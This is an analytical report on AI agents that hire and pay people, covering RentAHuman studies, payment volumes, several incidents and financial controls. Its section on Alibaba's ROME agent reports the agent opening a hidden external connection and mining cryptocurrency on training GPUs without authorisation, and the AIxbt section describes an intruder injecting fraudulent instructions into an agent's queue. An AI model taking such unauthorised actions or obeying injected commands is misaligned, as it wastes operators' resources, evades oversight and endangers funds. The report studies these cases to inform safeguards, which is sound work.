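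Humans took on the obligations that would have been hardest for an AI agent to meet. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and then handed it to Luna. The lease commits the tenant to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget, so a careful landlord would have wanted someone other than Luna to be responsible for the rent. Andon Market belongs to Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs wholly owns. The Stockholm café's website lists Vectorview AB as the operating company.

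Andon Labs also guaranteed the wages, which removed a worker's main reason to distrust an AI payer. This was decent, but it meant that the shop tested Luna's management and not whether people would rely on its promises. With the same skills and $100,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet but no company behind it, Luna would have had no landlord, no legal payroll and nobody to reassure the two people it hired.

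Andon Labs had its own reasons to run and publicise the trials. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses to run its businesses. But it also published many of its AI's mistakes, and The Next Web reports that it never expected the shop to make a profit. Anthropic also had an interest in its trial, which tested its own model on its own staff. Publicity may have improved the results by bringing in curious customers, or worsened them by attracting applicants who cared more about the AI than the job.

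None of the trials included a human-run shop for comparison. A human manager with the same $100,000, two jobs to fill and lease at $7,500 a month might also have lost money on a small gift shop. Several shops on each side would make the comparison more useful, because one bad employee or a good street corner can determine how a single shop does.

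## What market records and incident reports show about AI agents that pay

Andon Labs chose its AI managers, let them use its name and guaranteed the wages they promised. In an open marketplace, anyone can connect an AI agent and offer money to strangers, and the records include unsuccessful offers. The best documented of these is RentAHuman, a marketplace that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo opened at the start of February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks.

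Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate in a profile. An AI agent can search the profiles or post a bounty, which is a task with a stated payment, and choose among the applicants. It can release the money from escrow once it has received a photograph or other proof that the task was done. Agents use the service through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. People can also post bounties on the website.

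Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that RentAHuman adds 18 percent to the client's bill. Under the site's terms, the client is responsible for whatever the AI agent does and has to pay the people it hires. The agent is therefore spending someone else's money, as Luna did at Andon Market.

The first jobs were small and often strange. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions $100 for holding up a sign about working for an AI, and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing". Semafor reported that an AI agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. In most other reported cases, it is unclear whether the software or its owner first decided that a worker was needed.

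### A study of 303 bounties

Mehta and Deshkumar made the first measurements of RentAHuman. On 20 February 2026 they collected 303 bounties from the previous two weeks. One bounty can hire many people, and these had places for 12,049 workers in total. The median pay was $25 per worker.

Of the 303 bounties, 99 (32.7 percent) came through programmatic channels (the API or MCP). Mehta and Deshkumar identified the channel from the start of each poster's account number, which was in the site's public data. They then looked for signs that software had written or posted these bounties.

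One sign was the short gap between consecutive programmatic posts, a median of four minutes compared with 34 minutes for posts made on the website. One account posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Many bounties also had nearly identical titles, as if they came from a template. For some, workers had to send their results to a web address where a program would collect them. One system posted seven such bounties, for which workers had to phone an organisation such as a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer in a fixed format.

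All of this is good evidence of automation, but automation doesn't require an autonomous AI. Someone with an API key can write a ten-line script that posts 20 jobs from a spreadsheet, and the posts will be seconds apart and look alike. An AI model may also write a bounty after its user has told it whom to hire and what to pay. But an AI agent that uses the website through a browser would count as a human poster. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent a lower bound for this reason, but it could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of bounties that came from AI agents acting on their own.

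The site's own labels didn't help identify AI agents, because they listed the poster as human on 300 of the 303 bounties, including every one that came through the API or MCP.

More than half of the bounties (57.1 percent) appeared in the first five days of the study. After that, the programmatic share was 24.3 percent, which implies that it was about 39 percent in those first five days. Developers trying out something new may explain much of the difference.

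Some of the bounties were for help with abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk, impersonating someone at work, faking popularity on social networks or getting round identity checks.

### Applications and filled places

Mehta and Deshkumar's paper contains conflicting figures for how many people applied and how many places the payers filled. For applications, the text gives 50,953 and a table gives 29,953. The table is probably right, because its rows add up to 29,953 and that total fits the stated rate of 5.3 applications per 100 views. The two figures differ by exactly 21,000, so the higher one may be a slip.

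The other conflict is harder to resolve. The text describes 295 of the 303 bounties as filled, but the table shows that payers had filled only 0.8 percent of places, or about 96 of 12,049. Even one hire for each of the 295 bounties would have filled 2.4 percent. Perhaps 295 is a count of places. The underlying data may also be unreliable, since 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" showed no filled places.

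On any of the figures based on places, the applicants vastly outnumbered the people who got a job. There were about 100 applications for each filled place if payers filled 295, and about 310 if they filled 96. At the median pay of $25, all the filled places together would have been worth between about $2,400 and $7,400. (The average may have been higher than the median, so this is only a rough guide.)

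Payers had enough applicants, with about two and a half applications for every place, including the places that stayed empty. Workers who viewed a programmatic bounty were nearly as likely to apply as those who viewed a website one (4.8 percent compared with 5.5 percent). But programmatic payers filled only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of their places, while website payers filled 1.1 percent. This doesn't show that workers are happy to be paid by an AI, because they saw nearly every payer labelled as human.

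Some payers may have got the work without hiring anybody. One of the researchers applied for a bounty that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot with the application. The payer neither accepted the application nor paid. Escrow gave no protection because the researcher did the work before there was any agreement. The researchers ran this test only once, but if other payers did the same, it would explain why so many bounties closed with no worker assigned.

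The size of the whole market at that time is also uncertain. Semafor, citing WIRED, reported more than 11,000 job advertisements by 18 February, two days before the researchers collected their 303 bounties, so their sample may have been a small part of the total. But those bounties had 12,049 places, a similar number, so the site may have been counting places as advertisements.

### What happened to people who signed up

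The WIRED journalist Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on a website in February. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts that he first asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default of $50, and got no messages that afternoon. He cut his rate to $5 and still heard nothing.

Rogers then applied for bounties. He never got a reply about a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An AI agent accepted him almost at once for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but he found that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up and didn't do it. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, sometimes half an hour apart, and also emailed his work address.

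His last attempt was a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* adds that he took a taxi to collect the flyers, that his contact changed the meeting place during the ride, and that the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing and had paid for the taxi himself.

Rogers is one worker, and he turned down the only job that looked certain to go ahead. Still, the flower episode shows a limit to what an AI manager gains from constant supervision. The software could easily send another message, but Rogers had no reason to want the job, and the messages annoyed him.

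In March, an AI agent called Klawfman offered $270 to have a lobster set free, and a content creator, Karim Alvarez, returned one to the sea and filmed it walking on the ocean floor. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, Alvarez complained that he had worked on the job for two days and had not been paid. The agent wrote that the escrow had released the payment, and the people running the agent suggested that RentAHuman might be at fault. Those people had been involved in the job, so it was not fully automated. The agent got what it asked for, but Alvarez apparently had no way to enforce the deal except to complain in public.

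### Sign-ups and revenue

Within days of its launch, RentAHuman had more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active AI agents, or roughly 1,000 workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It had about 392,000 workers on 11 February, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). Liteplo's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* claims 500,000 users in two weeks.

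Growth then slowed sharply. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports 776,000 sign-ups in July, and Clubic found more than 800,000 profiles in September. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised "787k+" profiles. If these numbers are comparable, the site gained half a million people in its first two weeks and fewer than 300,000 in the next nine months, and may have shrunk slightly since September.

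These figures all come from the platform and count profiles, which are free to create. In February, workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to collect their pay, and Teletica, citing Gizmodo, reports that only a fraction of them had connected one. A $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco stayed open for days, even with hundreds of thousands of people registered. RentAHuman's front page doesn't show how many jobs workers have completed or how much they have been paid.

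Liteplo also claimed $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. This may have come from the workers, who could pay $9.99 a month for a verified badge and a higher place in the listings, according to Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*. About 2,000 subscribers, or 0.4 percent of the claimed users, would produce $20,000 a month. Commission on the filled places in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample would have been at most about $1,300, even at the 18 percent that the site charged later. If subscriptions explain most of the revenue, RentAHuman was earning far more from people looking for work than from those hiring them.

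### The market in the second half of 2026

iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, published in October, has the best figures from later in the year. Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and research director of the start-up Honor Education, examined 779 job offers on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 (87 percent) were labelled as coming from humans, 72 (9 percent) from AI agents or bots, and 31 from others. YeckehZaare warned that nobody can check the labels using the public data.

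The AI shares of a third in February and a tenth in October aren't directly comparable, because Mehta and Deshkumar counted the channel a post came through, while YeckehZaare counted what the poster claimed to be. In February, posters claimed to be something other than human on only three of 303 bounties, or 1 percent. By that measure the AI share rose to a tenth by October, but the site or its users may have begun to use the labels more carefully.

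Liteplo told the Spanish newspaper El País that most offers come from people who manage or use AI agents. The front page now seems designed for them too, with options to plan a sign campaign, compare two designs or run a user test, and to choose a worker themselves or let an AI agent do it.

In YeckehZaare's analysis, 48.5 percent of the offers were for in-person errands, while only 14 of the bounties in the February study required someone to be in a particular place. The market may have moved towards work that software can't do, though the studies may also have classified jobs differently.

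Some of these jobs paid. A Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, offered $70 for someone to stand in a Budapest square with a sign reading, in Hungarian and English, that an AI had hired them. Somebody did it for two hours. The sign was untrue, because Weiler had posted the job himself as part of an art project. In Porto, somebody accepted 9 euros to walk in circles outside the town hall for ten minutes and film it. The advertisement gave no reason. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) judges the platform's success symbolic for now.

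Four workers told El País that they had got little from the site and that no AI had ever hired them. One of them, Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, who researches AI, said some clients hadn't paid for tasks he had accepted and others had paid only after he insisted. He had three dollars in his account. Four people are too few to represent hundreds of thousands, but their experience matches Rogers's eight months earlier.

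Pérez Tempranillo also suggested that an AI has hired someone only if the AI itself made the decision to hire. An agent with a larger task makes that decision when it decides for itself that a designer should draw the logo. If a user asks the agent to find and hire a craftsman, the user has made the decision, even if the software does everything else. By that test, Weiler's job wasn't an AI hiring a human, but the convention's beer delivery probably was.

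Software was sending small jobs to people long before RentAHuman. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers and companies paid people a few cents to label an image or answer a survey, opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Its customers could also post tasks through an API. They used it because they had thousands of similar tasks that computers did badly at the time. RentAHuman has plenty of workers but not yet a common task that many AI agents need done. YeckehZaare also thinks the site has proved that many people will take jobs from AI agents, but hasn't proved that many agents are hiring. He expects more activity once agents can act and pay on their own.

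In February, Hindustan Times found that workers on the site could receive only cryptocurrency, but by July JURIST's commentator found card payments and bank transfers. When he signed up from Iran, he learned that bounties weren't available in his country. An AI agent on the platform can hire people in many countries for a few dollars, but only where a payment company will send the money.

### How much money moves through x402

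x402, the standard that lets software pay for things over the web, produces a public record because most of its payments are on blockchains. The totals have looked impressive. Around the end of 2025, the project's website was advertising about 75 million payments in 30 days, worth about $24 million. The average payment was therefore about 32 cents.

Speculation caused much of the early growth. In October 2025, people could buy a new token called PING by sending about $1 at a time through x402. That month, x402 handled nearly 500,000 payments in one week, more than 100 times as many as four weeks earlier. The payments were real, but they came mostly from people hoping to resell the token at a higher price rather than buying a service that an AI agent needed.

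By March 2026 the totals were much lower. Artemis, a company that analyses blockchain activity, counted about 131,000 payments a day, worth about $28,000 in all. At that rate, x402 would carry $840,000 in 30 days, around 3 or 4 percent of the sum on the website a few months before. The two counts may not cover the same blockchains, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Artemis also estimated that about half of the payments were artificial, such as those made by developers testing their software or people paying themselves to make a service look popular. Analysts can spot some of these payments when the same person seems to have funded both the buyer's wallet and the seller's, but a careful person can fund the two separately. The number of payments is particularly easy to inflate. Someone who sends one cent between two wallets 10,000 times adds 10,000 payments to the count but only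 $100 to the total value.

Even the genuine half is weak evidence of hiring, because either a person or a program may have signed a payment, and most sellers offer data or computing, not human labour. If the whole $28,000 a day had gone to people at $25 an hour, it would have bought 1,120 hours of work, enough for 140 people working eight hours each. Human workers must have received far less. These measurements are from March, but they fit Allen and colleagues' judgement in August that cryptocurrency still had little traction in payments.

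### Truth Terminal's fortune

Market records include many routine transactions, while reporters write about an AI agent's money mainly when something strange happens to it. Incident reports can therefore show that an event is possible, but not how often it happens.

The most famous case is Truth Terminal, an AI model that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and programmer from New Zealand, launched it in 2024. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange with it on X. In October, a stranger created a joke token called GOAT, based on an invented religion in Truth Terminal's posts, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Speculators sent GOAT and other tokens to the model's wallet, and within weeks these holdings were worth more than $1 million at market prices. Later estimates put their peak value in the tens of millions of dollars.

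Truth Terminal, which news stories called the first AI millionaire, neither held nor owned the money. Ayrey controlled the wallet and, by his own account, screened the model's posts. He later set up a foundation, the Truth Collective, to hold the assets until the law allows an AI to own itself, as he hopes it will.

Ayrey's experiment shows that an AI model can attract a lot of money without selling any ordinary product. People gave it tokens because its attention could raise the tokens' price, just as a company might send free shoes to a celebrity. Strangers also worked for it without pay, as others had for Satoshi, because they hoped to profit from the tokens they created and publicised. But this depended on a fashion, and GOAT later lost more than 90 percent of its peak value, so a payer couldn't rely on such a fortune to cover next year's wages.

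### Lobstar Wilde's gift

In February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, released an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde. He gave it about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn this into $1 million. It also held about 5 percent of a token that a stranger had created in its name. Unlike Truth Terminal, it could make transfers without anyone's approval.

Within days, somebody on X asked Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL (roughly $300 in the Solana blockchain's currency) and said an uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent decided to help, but it sent about 52 million of its own tokens, practically all it had. Published valuations of the gift range from $250,000 to about $440,000. The transfer is visible on the blockchain, and nobody could reverse it.

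According to Pash, the agent had crashed and restarted shortly before. It recovered its personality from its logs, but not its knowledge of what was in the wallet, so it didn't realise how much it was sending. Some outsiders suspected a misplaced decimal point. Pash's explanation is probably better because he had access to the logs, although he also had an interest in how people saw his project. Like Luna with its staff handbook, Lobstar Wilde had forgotten something it needed, and it lost most of its wealth in a single message as a result.

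The recipient sold the tokens quickly and reportedly got only about $40,000, or 9 to 16 percent of the published valuations, because there were so few buyers. Any AI agent whose wealth is in a thinly traded token has the same problem. If its wallet appears to hold $1 million, the agent might be able to hire only $100,000 worth of labour, depending on the token and how fast it has to sell.

### The theft from AIxbt

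AIxbt is an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X. On 18 March 2025 it sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, to a thief. Many people assumed somebody had talked the agent into the transfer, as customers had talked Claudius into discounts.

The developer, who uses the name rxbt, said instead that an intruder had got into the dashboard used to control the agent and put two fraudulent replies into its queue. The agent made the transfer when it processed them. According to rxbt, nobody had manipulated the AI model itself. The developer responded by moving to new servers and replacing the keys. The transfer is on the public record, but the only explanation of how the thief got in comes from the developer.

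If that account is right, a cleverer or more suspicious AI model might not have prevented the loss. The intruder gave instructions through the channel the agent was built to obey, much as someone with a stolen password can give orders to a company's bank. An AI agent that holds money must be able to tell who is instructing it. This also matters to workers who depend on the agent for wages, since a thief could take the money meant for them.

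### A training agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the other incidents, a human gave the AI agent money or tokens. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba described an agent that tried to obtain some itself. The primary account is a short passage in the technical report the team published at the end of 2025 on an AI agent called ROME.

The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to complete a task and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. ROME could write and run programs on Alibaba's cloud computers. One morning the cloud service's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary break-in or a configuration mistake. But the violations kept recurring, and the researchers checked the training records and found that the violations coincided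 with periods when the agent was running its own commands.

In one case the agent opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors assigned to its training. Nobody had asked for either, and the tasks didn't require them. The team described the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent that could use tools freely.

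The evidence doesn't settle whether the agent wanted money, though many people took its behaviour as a sign that it did. The report gives no figure for what the agent mined and doesn't identify a wallet that received it, and there is no sign that the agent tried to spend anything. Human intruders commonly install hidden connections and mining programs on cloud servers, so ROME may have copied a pattern from its training data. Nobody outside the team appears to have reproduced the behaviour.

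Cryptocurrency mining is an unusually easy way for an AI agent to start earning money. The agent doesn't have to find a customer, pass an identity check or do work that anyone will judge, because the network pays whoever solves the puzzle. It does need a lot of computing power, which ROME had only because Alibaba was paying for it. Diverting processors to mining raised the cost of training, and the researchers learned of the problem from the firewall rather than by watching the agent.

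## How well financial controls work, according to rules, audits and enforcement records

Lobstar Wilde could give away nearly everything it had because nothing limited the size of its transfers. Its operator could have set a limit. Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers can stop transfers at other points, labour platforms can refuse to list a job, and courts can punish whoever was responsible. The rules for each are easy to find, but evidence of how well they work is much harder to find.

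### Limits an operator can set

The simplest control is a cap on each payment. A $500 cap would have reduced Lobstar Wilde's gift, which people valued at $250,000 or more, to at most a five-hundredth of that size. But such a cap doesn't limit the number of payments. An AI agent that makes 40 payments a day under a $500 cap can still move $20,000 a day, enough to hire 100 people for eight hours each at $25 an hour.

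The operator therefore also needs a cumulative cap, which limits the total over a period. If the agent can make n payments a day of up to c dollars each, the daily cap is D, and the operator takes T days to notice a problem, the most he can lose is

T × min(n·c, D)

If the per-payment cap is the only limit, an operator who checks the account every three days could lose $60,000. A daily cap of $2,000 would reduce that to $6,000. The daily cap has to cover all the operator's AI agents together, because ten agents with separate daily caps of $2,000 could still spend $20,000 a day.

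Tight caps get in the way of ordinary hiring. A full-time worker at $25 an hour earns $1,000 a week, twice the cap on a single payment. The operator can allow larger payments to a list of approved payees and require a person to approve anyone new. Such a list might also have stopped the theft from AIxbt, but only if the developer had kept it outside the agent's dashboard, which the thief had got into. Even with all these limits in place, an operator may still pay $500 for work that nobody did.

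Marino and Juels call for research on spending limits and other safeguards for AI agents that use cryptocurrency. They want developers to test before release whether agents tend to create fraudulent smart contracts, hide transactions or trade on illegal markets. They would also test agents that have no wallet, because an agent might learn to use cryptocurrency by itself, and an operator's limits apply only to accounts the operator knows about.

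Another of their suggestions is a wallet that needs several signatures, from people or from AI agents the operator trusts more. If one reviewer misses 20 percent of bad payments, requiring two independent reviewers to sign cuts this to 4 percent. Many such wallets accept any two signatures out of three, so that one lost key or absent colleague doesn't block every payment. If all three reviewers see each payment and each misses 20 percent of the bad ones, the chance that at least two sign a bad payment is

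3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10 percent, half the rate for a single reviewer. These figures depend on the reviewers making different mistakes, unlike Claudius and its AI chief executive, which ran on the same model.

People review poorly when they have too much to review. Checking 200 payments a day at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes, and if one payment in 500 is bad, the reviewer will typically see one only every two or three days and may soon approve everything. Marino and Juels want researchers to study how AI agents might trick people into this kind of rubber-stamping. They suggest asking for proof of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app, only when a payment looks unusual.

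Marino and Juels also propose reversible transfers, switches that disable a harmful smart contract, and better tools for spotting AI agents' activity on blockchains. Reversible transfers could have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but they could also let a dishonest payer take back wages, so a neutral party would have to approve each reversal. Marino and Juels would apply such controls narrowly, to AI agents, to avoid losing other blockchain users' support. That will be difficult if they are right that it is hard to tell which accounts AI agents are using. They offer these proposals as a research agenda and report no tests of them.

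### What the rules require of financial companies

An operator's own limits do not protect against an operator who means to break the law. The main controls on such people are in the financial system. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Banks must identify their customers, including the people who ultimately own or control a company (its beneficial owners). They must also check riskier customers more closely and report suspicious payments to the authorities.

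Since 2019 the standards have also covered cryptocurrency exchanges and companies that hold cryptocurrency for others. The standards place no duties on people who keep their own private keys, so an AI agent with its own wallet would usually face these checks only when it, or a worker it had paid, used an exchange.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 set up a federal system for regulating stablecoins. The Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, and its sanctions office, OFAC, proposed some of the detailed rules in April 2026. Their proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), would classify issuers as financial institutions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it would also create the first explicit US requirement for any group of companies to run an effective sanctions-compliance programme.

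The proposed rule would require payment stablecoin issuers to be technically able to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Their duties would cover later trading in a token as well as its first sale, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). But the proposal leaves out the Act's requirements for identifying customers, according to Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements*. Comments were due by 9 June 2026 and the duties would start 12 months after a final rule, so they can't begin before mid-2027, although the Act itself takes effect by 18 January 2027.

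The United States has loosened its rules on disclosing who owns a company. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which expected about 32 million to do so. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies, so only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States now have to report, and they needn't name American owners. Banks must still identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company that becomes a customer, along with one person who controls it. A company run by software might therefore exist without telling the government who owns or controls it, but it would have trouble opening a bank account.

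The European Union's written rules are stricter. Since the end of 2024, cryptocurrency companies there have had to attach the sender's and recipient's names to transfers of any size. From July 2027, an EU regulation will also bar them from offering anonymous accounts.

None of these rules makes AI agents a separate kind of customer, so an American or European company whose AI agent pays people has to work out its duties from rules written for instructions given by a person. In voluntary guidance published in January 2026, Singapore's government advised companies to limit what their AI agents can access and to require human approval before actions that are hard to undo, including payments.

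### An audit of firms that set up companies

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and wrote to firms that set up shell companies, to test whether those firms follow the international rules. A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most are lawful, but they can own property and hold bank accounts, and if nobody recorded who bought one, the police can trace money only as far as the company.

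The researchers posed as 21 consultants who wanted a company and some confidentiality. They made 7,466 email approaches to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, nearly all asking what identity documents the firm needed. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document. This includes the 22 percent of replies in which the firm asked for no identification.

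More than half the approaches got no reply. Some firms might have been suspicious of the customer, so the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless enquiry, and most ignored that too. If silence counts as a refusal, about 8 percent of approaches in the international sample and about 9 percent in a separate American sample led to an offer without identification.

The researchers also randomly assigned different versions of the email to see what made firms more careful. The table shows some results from the international sample.

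| Version of the email | Approaches | Offer without ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentioned penalties for breaking the rules | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Signs of corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

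Firms were just as likely to offer an untraceable company to an apparently corrupt customer as to an ordinary one, though they were more cautious about terrorism. When the customer offered extra money, demands for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. The researchers write that these demands "fell precipitously", which is too strong, especially as offers without any identification also fell.

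Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In the American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. Several countries that regulate these firms had nearly perfect compliance, so identity checks can work where regulators enforce them. BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds* adds that firms were less willing to allow anonymity when an email named the US tax authority. They may have feared an agency that could fine them more than they feared an international standard.

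An 8 percent failure rate is more serious than it may sound, because a customer whom one firm turns away can write to another. The protection therefore depends more on how many firms are careless than on how the average firm behaves.

The researchers only exchanged emails with the firms and never bought a company, so a firm that promised to need no documents might have asked for some before finishing the paperwork. Another limit is that they found the firms through web searches, since many countries keep no list of them. The journal article *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports a related audit of 176 countries.

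Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the original audit with a repeat in 2020–21 that made about 5,400 approaches. Firms offered their services without requiring identification in 10 percent of approaches, up from 8.7 percent, and demanded certified documents in 5.6 percent, down from 9.7 percent. The comparison, which the researchers call tentative because the list of firms had changed, shows no improvement over a decade in which many governments tightened their rules.

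They also compared how strict each country's rules were in 2010 with how well its firms did in the first audit. Firms in stricter countries did better, but strictness accounted for only about 17 percent of the differences between countries. The United States stood out for having much better rules than practice.

Public registers of company owners became common between the two audits, but nobody checked the entries. One entry in Britain's register, for example, was "Mr XXXXXX". Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and owners since November 2025, so the audits can't show how well its current system works.

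### Banks and borrowed names

A company needs a bank account or something similar to be much use for paying people. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, some suggested tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Nielson (2021) reports that banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk", which surprised the scholars whom the researchers had asked what they expected.

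ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) found that banks were insensitive to customers' risk, and concluded that they turn a blind eye to risky customers. They may, but a bank that is strict with everyone, by asking every customer for a passport or ignoring every email from a stranger, would also treat risky and harmless companies alike. The finding shows that banks don't target their checks as the rules intend, but not that an AI agent could easily open an account.

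Even a careful check can identify the wrong person. Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Signatures for Sale*, studied nominees, who act as a company's director or shareholder on someone else's behalf. Nominees have lawful uses, but a bank that checks only a nominee's passport doesn't learn who gives the orders. The Americans who lent their names to North Korea's disguised workers created the same problem for employers. Someone hiding an AI agent's control of a company could also use a nominee, though the nominee might take the money or go to the police.

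### How much money the authorities catch

Another measure of how well financial controls work is the share of criminal money that authorities seize, which estimates suggest is small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities probably seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of the criminal money that passes through the world's financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries froze about 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated about 1.1 percent.

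These percentages are rough, because nobody knows how much criminals earn. If the UN's estimate of criminal money was twice the true amount, the real share was still only 0.4 percent. The percentages also leave out any crime the controls deterred. If controls deter people from laundering $40 million out of a potential $100 million, and the police seize $1 million of the rest, the published share will be less than 2 percent even though the controls prevented 40 percent of the laundering.

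The totals for frozen stablecoins are easier to check, because each freeze appears on the blockchain. AMLBot, a compliance software company, found that Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025. Circle froze about $109 million at 372 addresses over the same period. Tether has more tokens in circulation, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Circle generally waits for a legal order, while Tether acts more readily on police requests.

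The average frozen address held roughly $450,000 at Tether and $290,000 at Circle. An AI agent with $5,000 to spend on errands would hold far less, and investigators may not think it worth their time. The averages could include many small freezes, though, and the totals don't show how much was criminal money, how much the issuers later released or how much victims got back.

Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency crime, estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, mostly in stablecoins. Dividing the amount that issuers froze by this total would give a misleading estimate of the share of criminal stablecoins they freeze, because the same dollar may be counted at several addresses but is frozen only once. Marino and Juels note that money launderers still like stablecoins, which suggests that freezing has a limited effect.

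A freeze also can't undo earlier hiring. If an AI agent starts with $50,000 and pays workers $2,000 a day, a freeze after ten days keeps the remaining $30,000 from being spent, but people have already done ten days of work. Freezing may still stop a long project, because the agent can't meet the next payroll, but it does less against a single harmful errand.

### What tighter checks would cost

A stricter check catches more wrongdoers but also stops more innocent people. If 100 of a payment company's million customers are secretly using AI agents to hire people for crimes, a check that detects 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 90 guilty customers and about 10,000 innocent ones. More than 99 percent of the customers whose payments it delays will be innocent. The company can avoid much of this harm by investigating each case before freezing anything,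 but it must then pay for about 10,000 investigations.

Workers bear some of this burden. RentAHuman refused bounties to a lawyer in Iran, a commentator for JURIST, without citing any law. He argues that compliance software tends to block far more than sanctions require, and gives the example of an Iranian student who can't join a chess website. People in countries with weak banking systems may benefit most from online work but also have the most trouble collecting their pay. A company might still reasonably ban all Iranian customers rather than pay to check each one, particularly if one mistake could lead to a large fine.

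Identity checks also create records that criminals can steal. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its customer-support workers for the data of nearly 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents, which Coinbase held because it had to know who its customers were. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against another control, finding that opening registers of company owners to the general public interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

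The evidence that more paperwork has stopped much crime is weak, so enforcing existing checks on large sums seems better than requiring a passport for every $25 errand. Payment companies would have to add up each payer's small payments, because a large sum can be split into many small ones. An operator needs a cumulative cap for the same reason.

### Screening jobs on labour platforms

A labour platform can see what the payer is asking for, while a bank usually sees only an amount and a name. Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that RentAHuman used this advantage in its first weeks. Bounties for up to 100 new accounts stayed on the site for their full term, and several suspect bounties carried its "certified" badge. Ordinary tools for blocking bots wouldn't have helped, because the automated posts came through channels the site provides for software.

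Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple screening could have worked by writing seven rules and applying them to the 303 bounties they had collected. Several rules flagged particular kinds of wording, such as requests to open accounts or share passwords. Another flagged attempts to move the conversation or payment off the site. A rule for bounties that offered many places at low pay flagged 35 by itself. Together the rules flagged 52 bounties, and Mehta and Deshkumar count all but one of these flags as correct.

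The rules would probably do worse on new bounties, because Mehta and Deshkumar fitted them to the 303 they had already read and labelled. They say this order prevents circularity, and it did keep the rules from influencing the original labels. But it can't show how many unfamiliar kinds of abuse the rules would miss. After the rules flagged two borderline bounties, Mehta and Deshkumar re-examined them and counted both as abuse.

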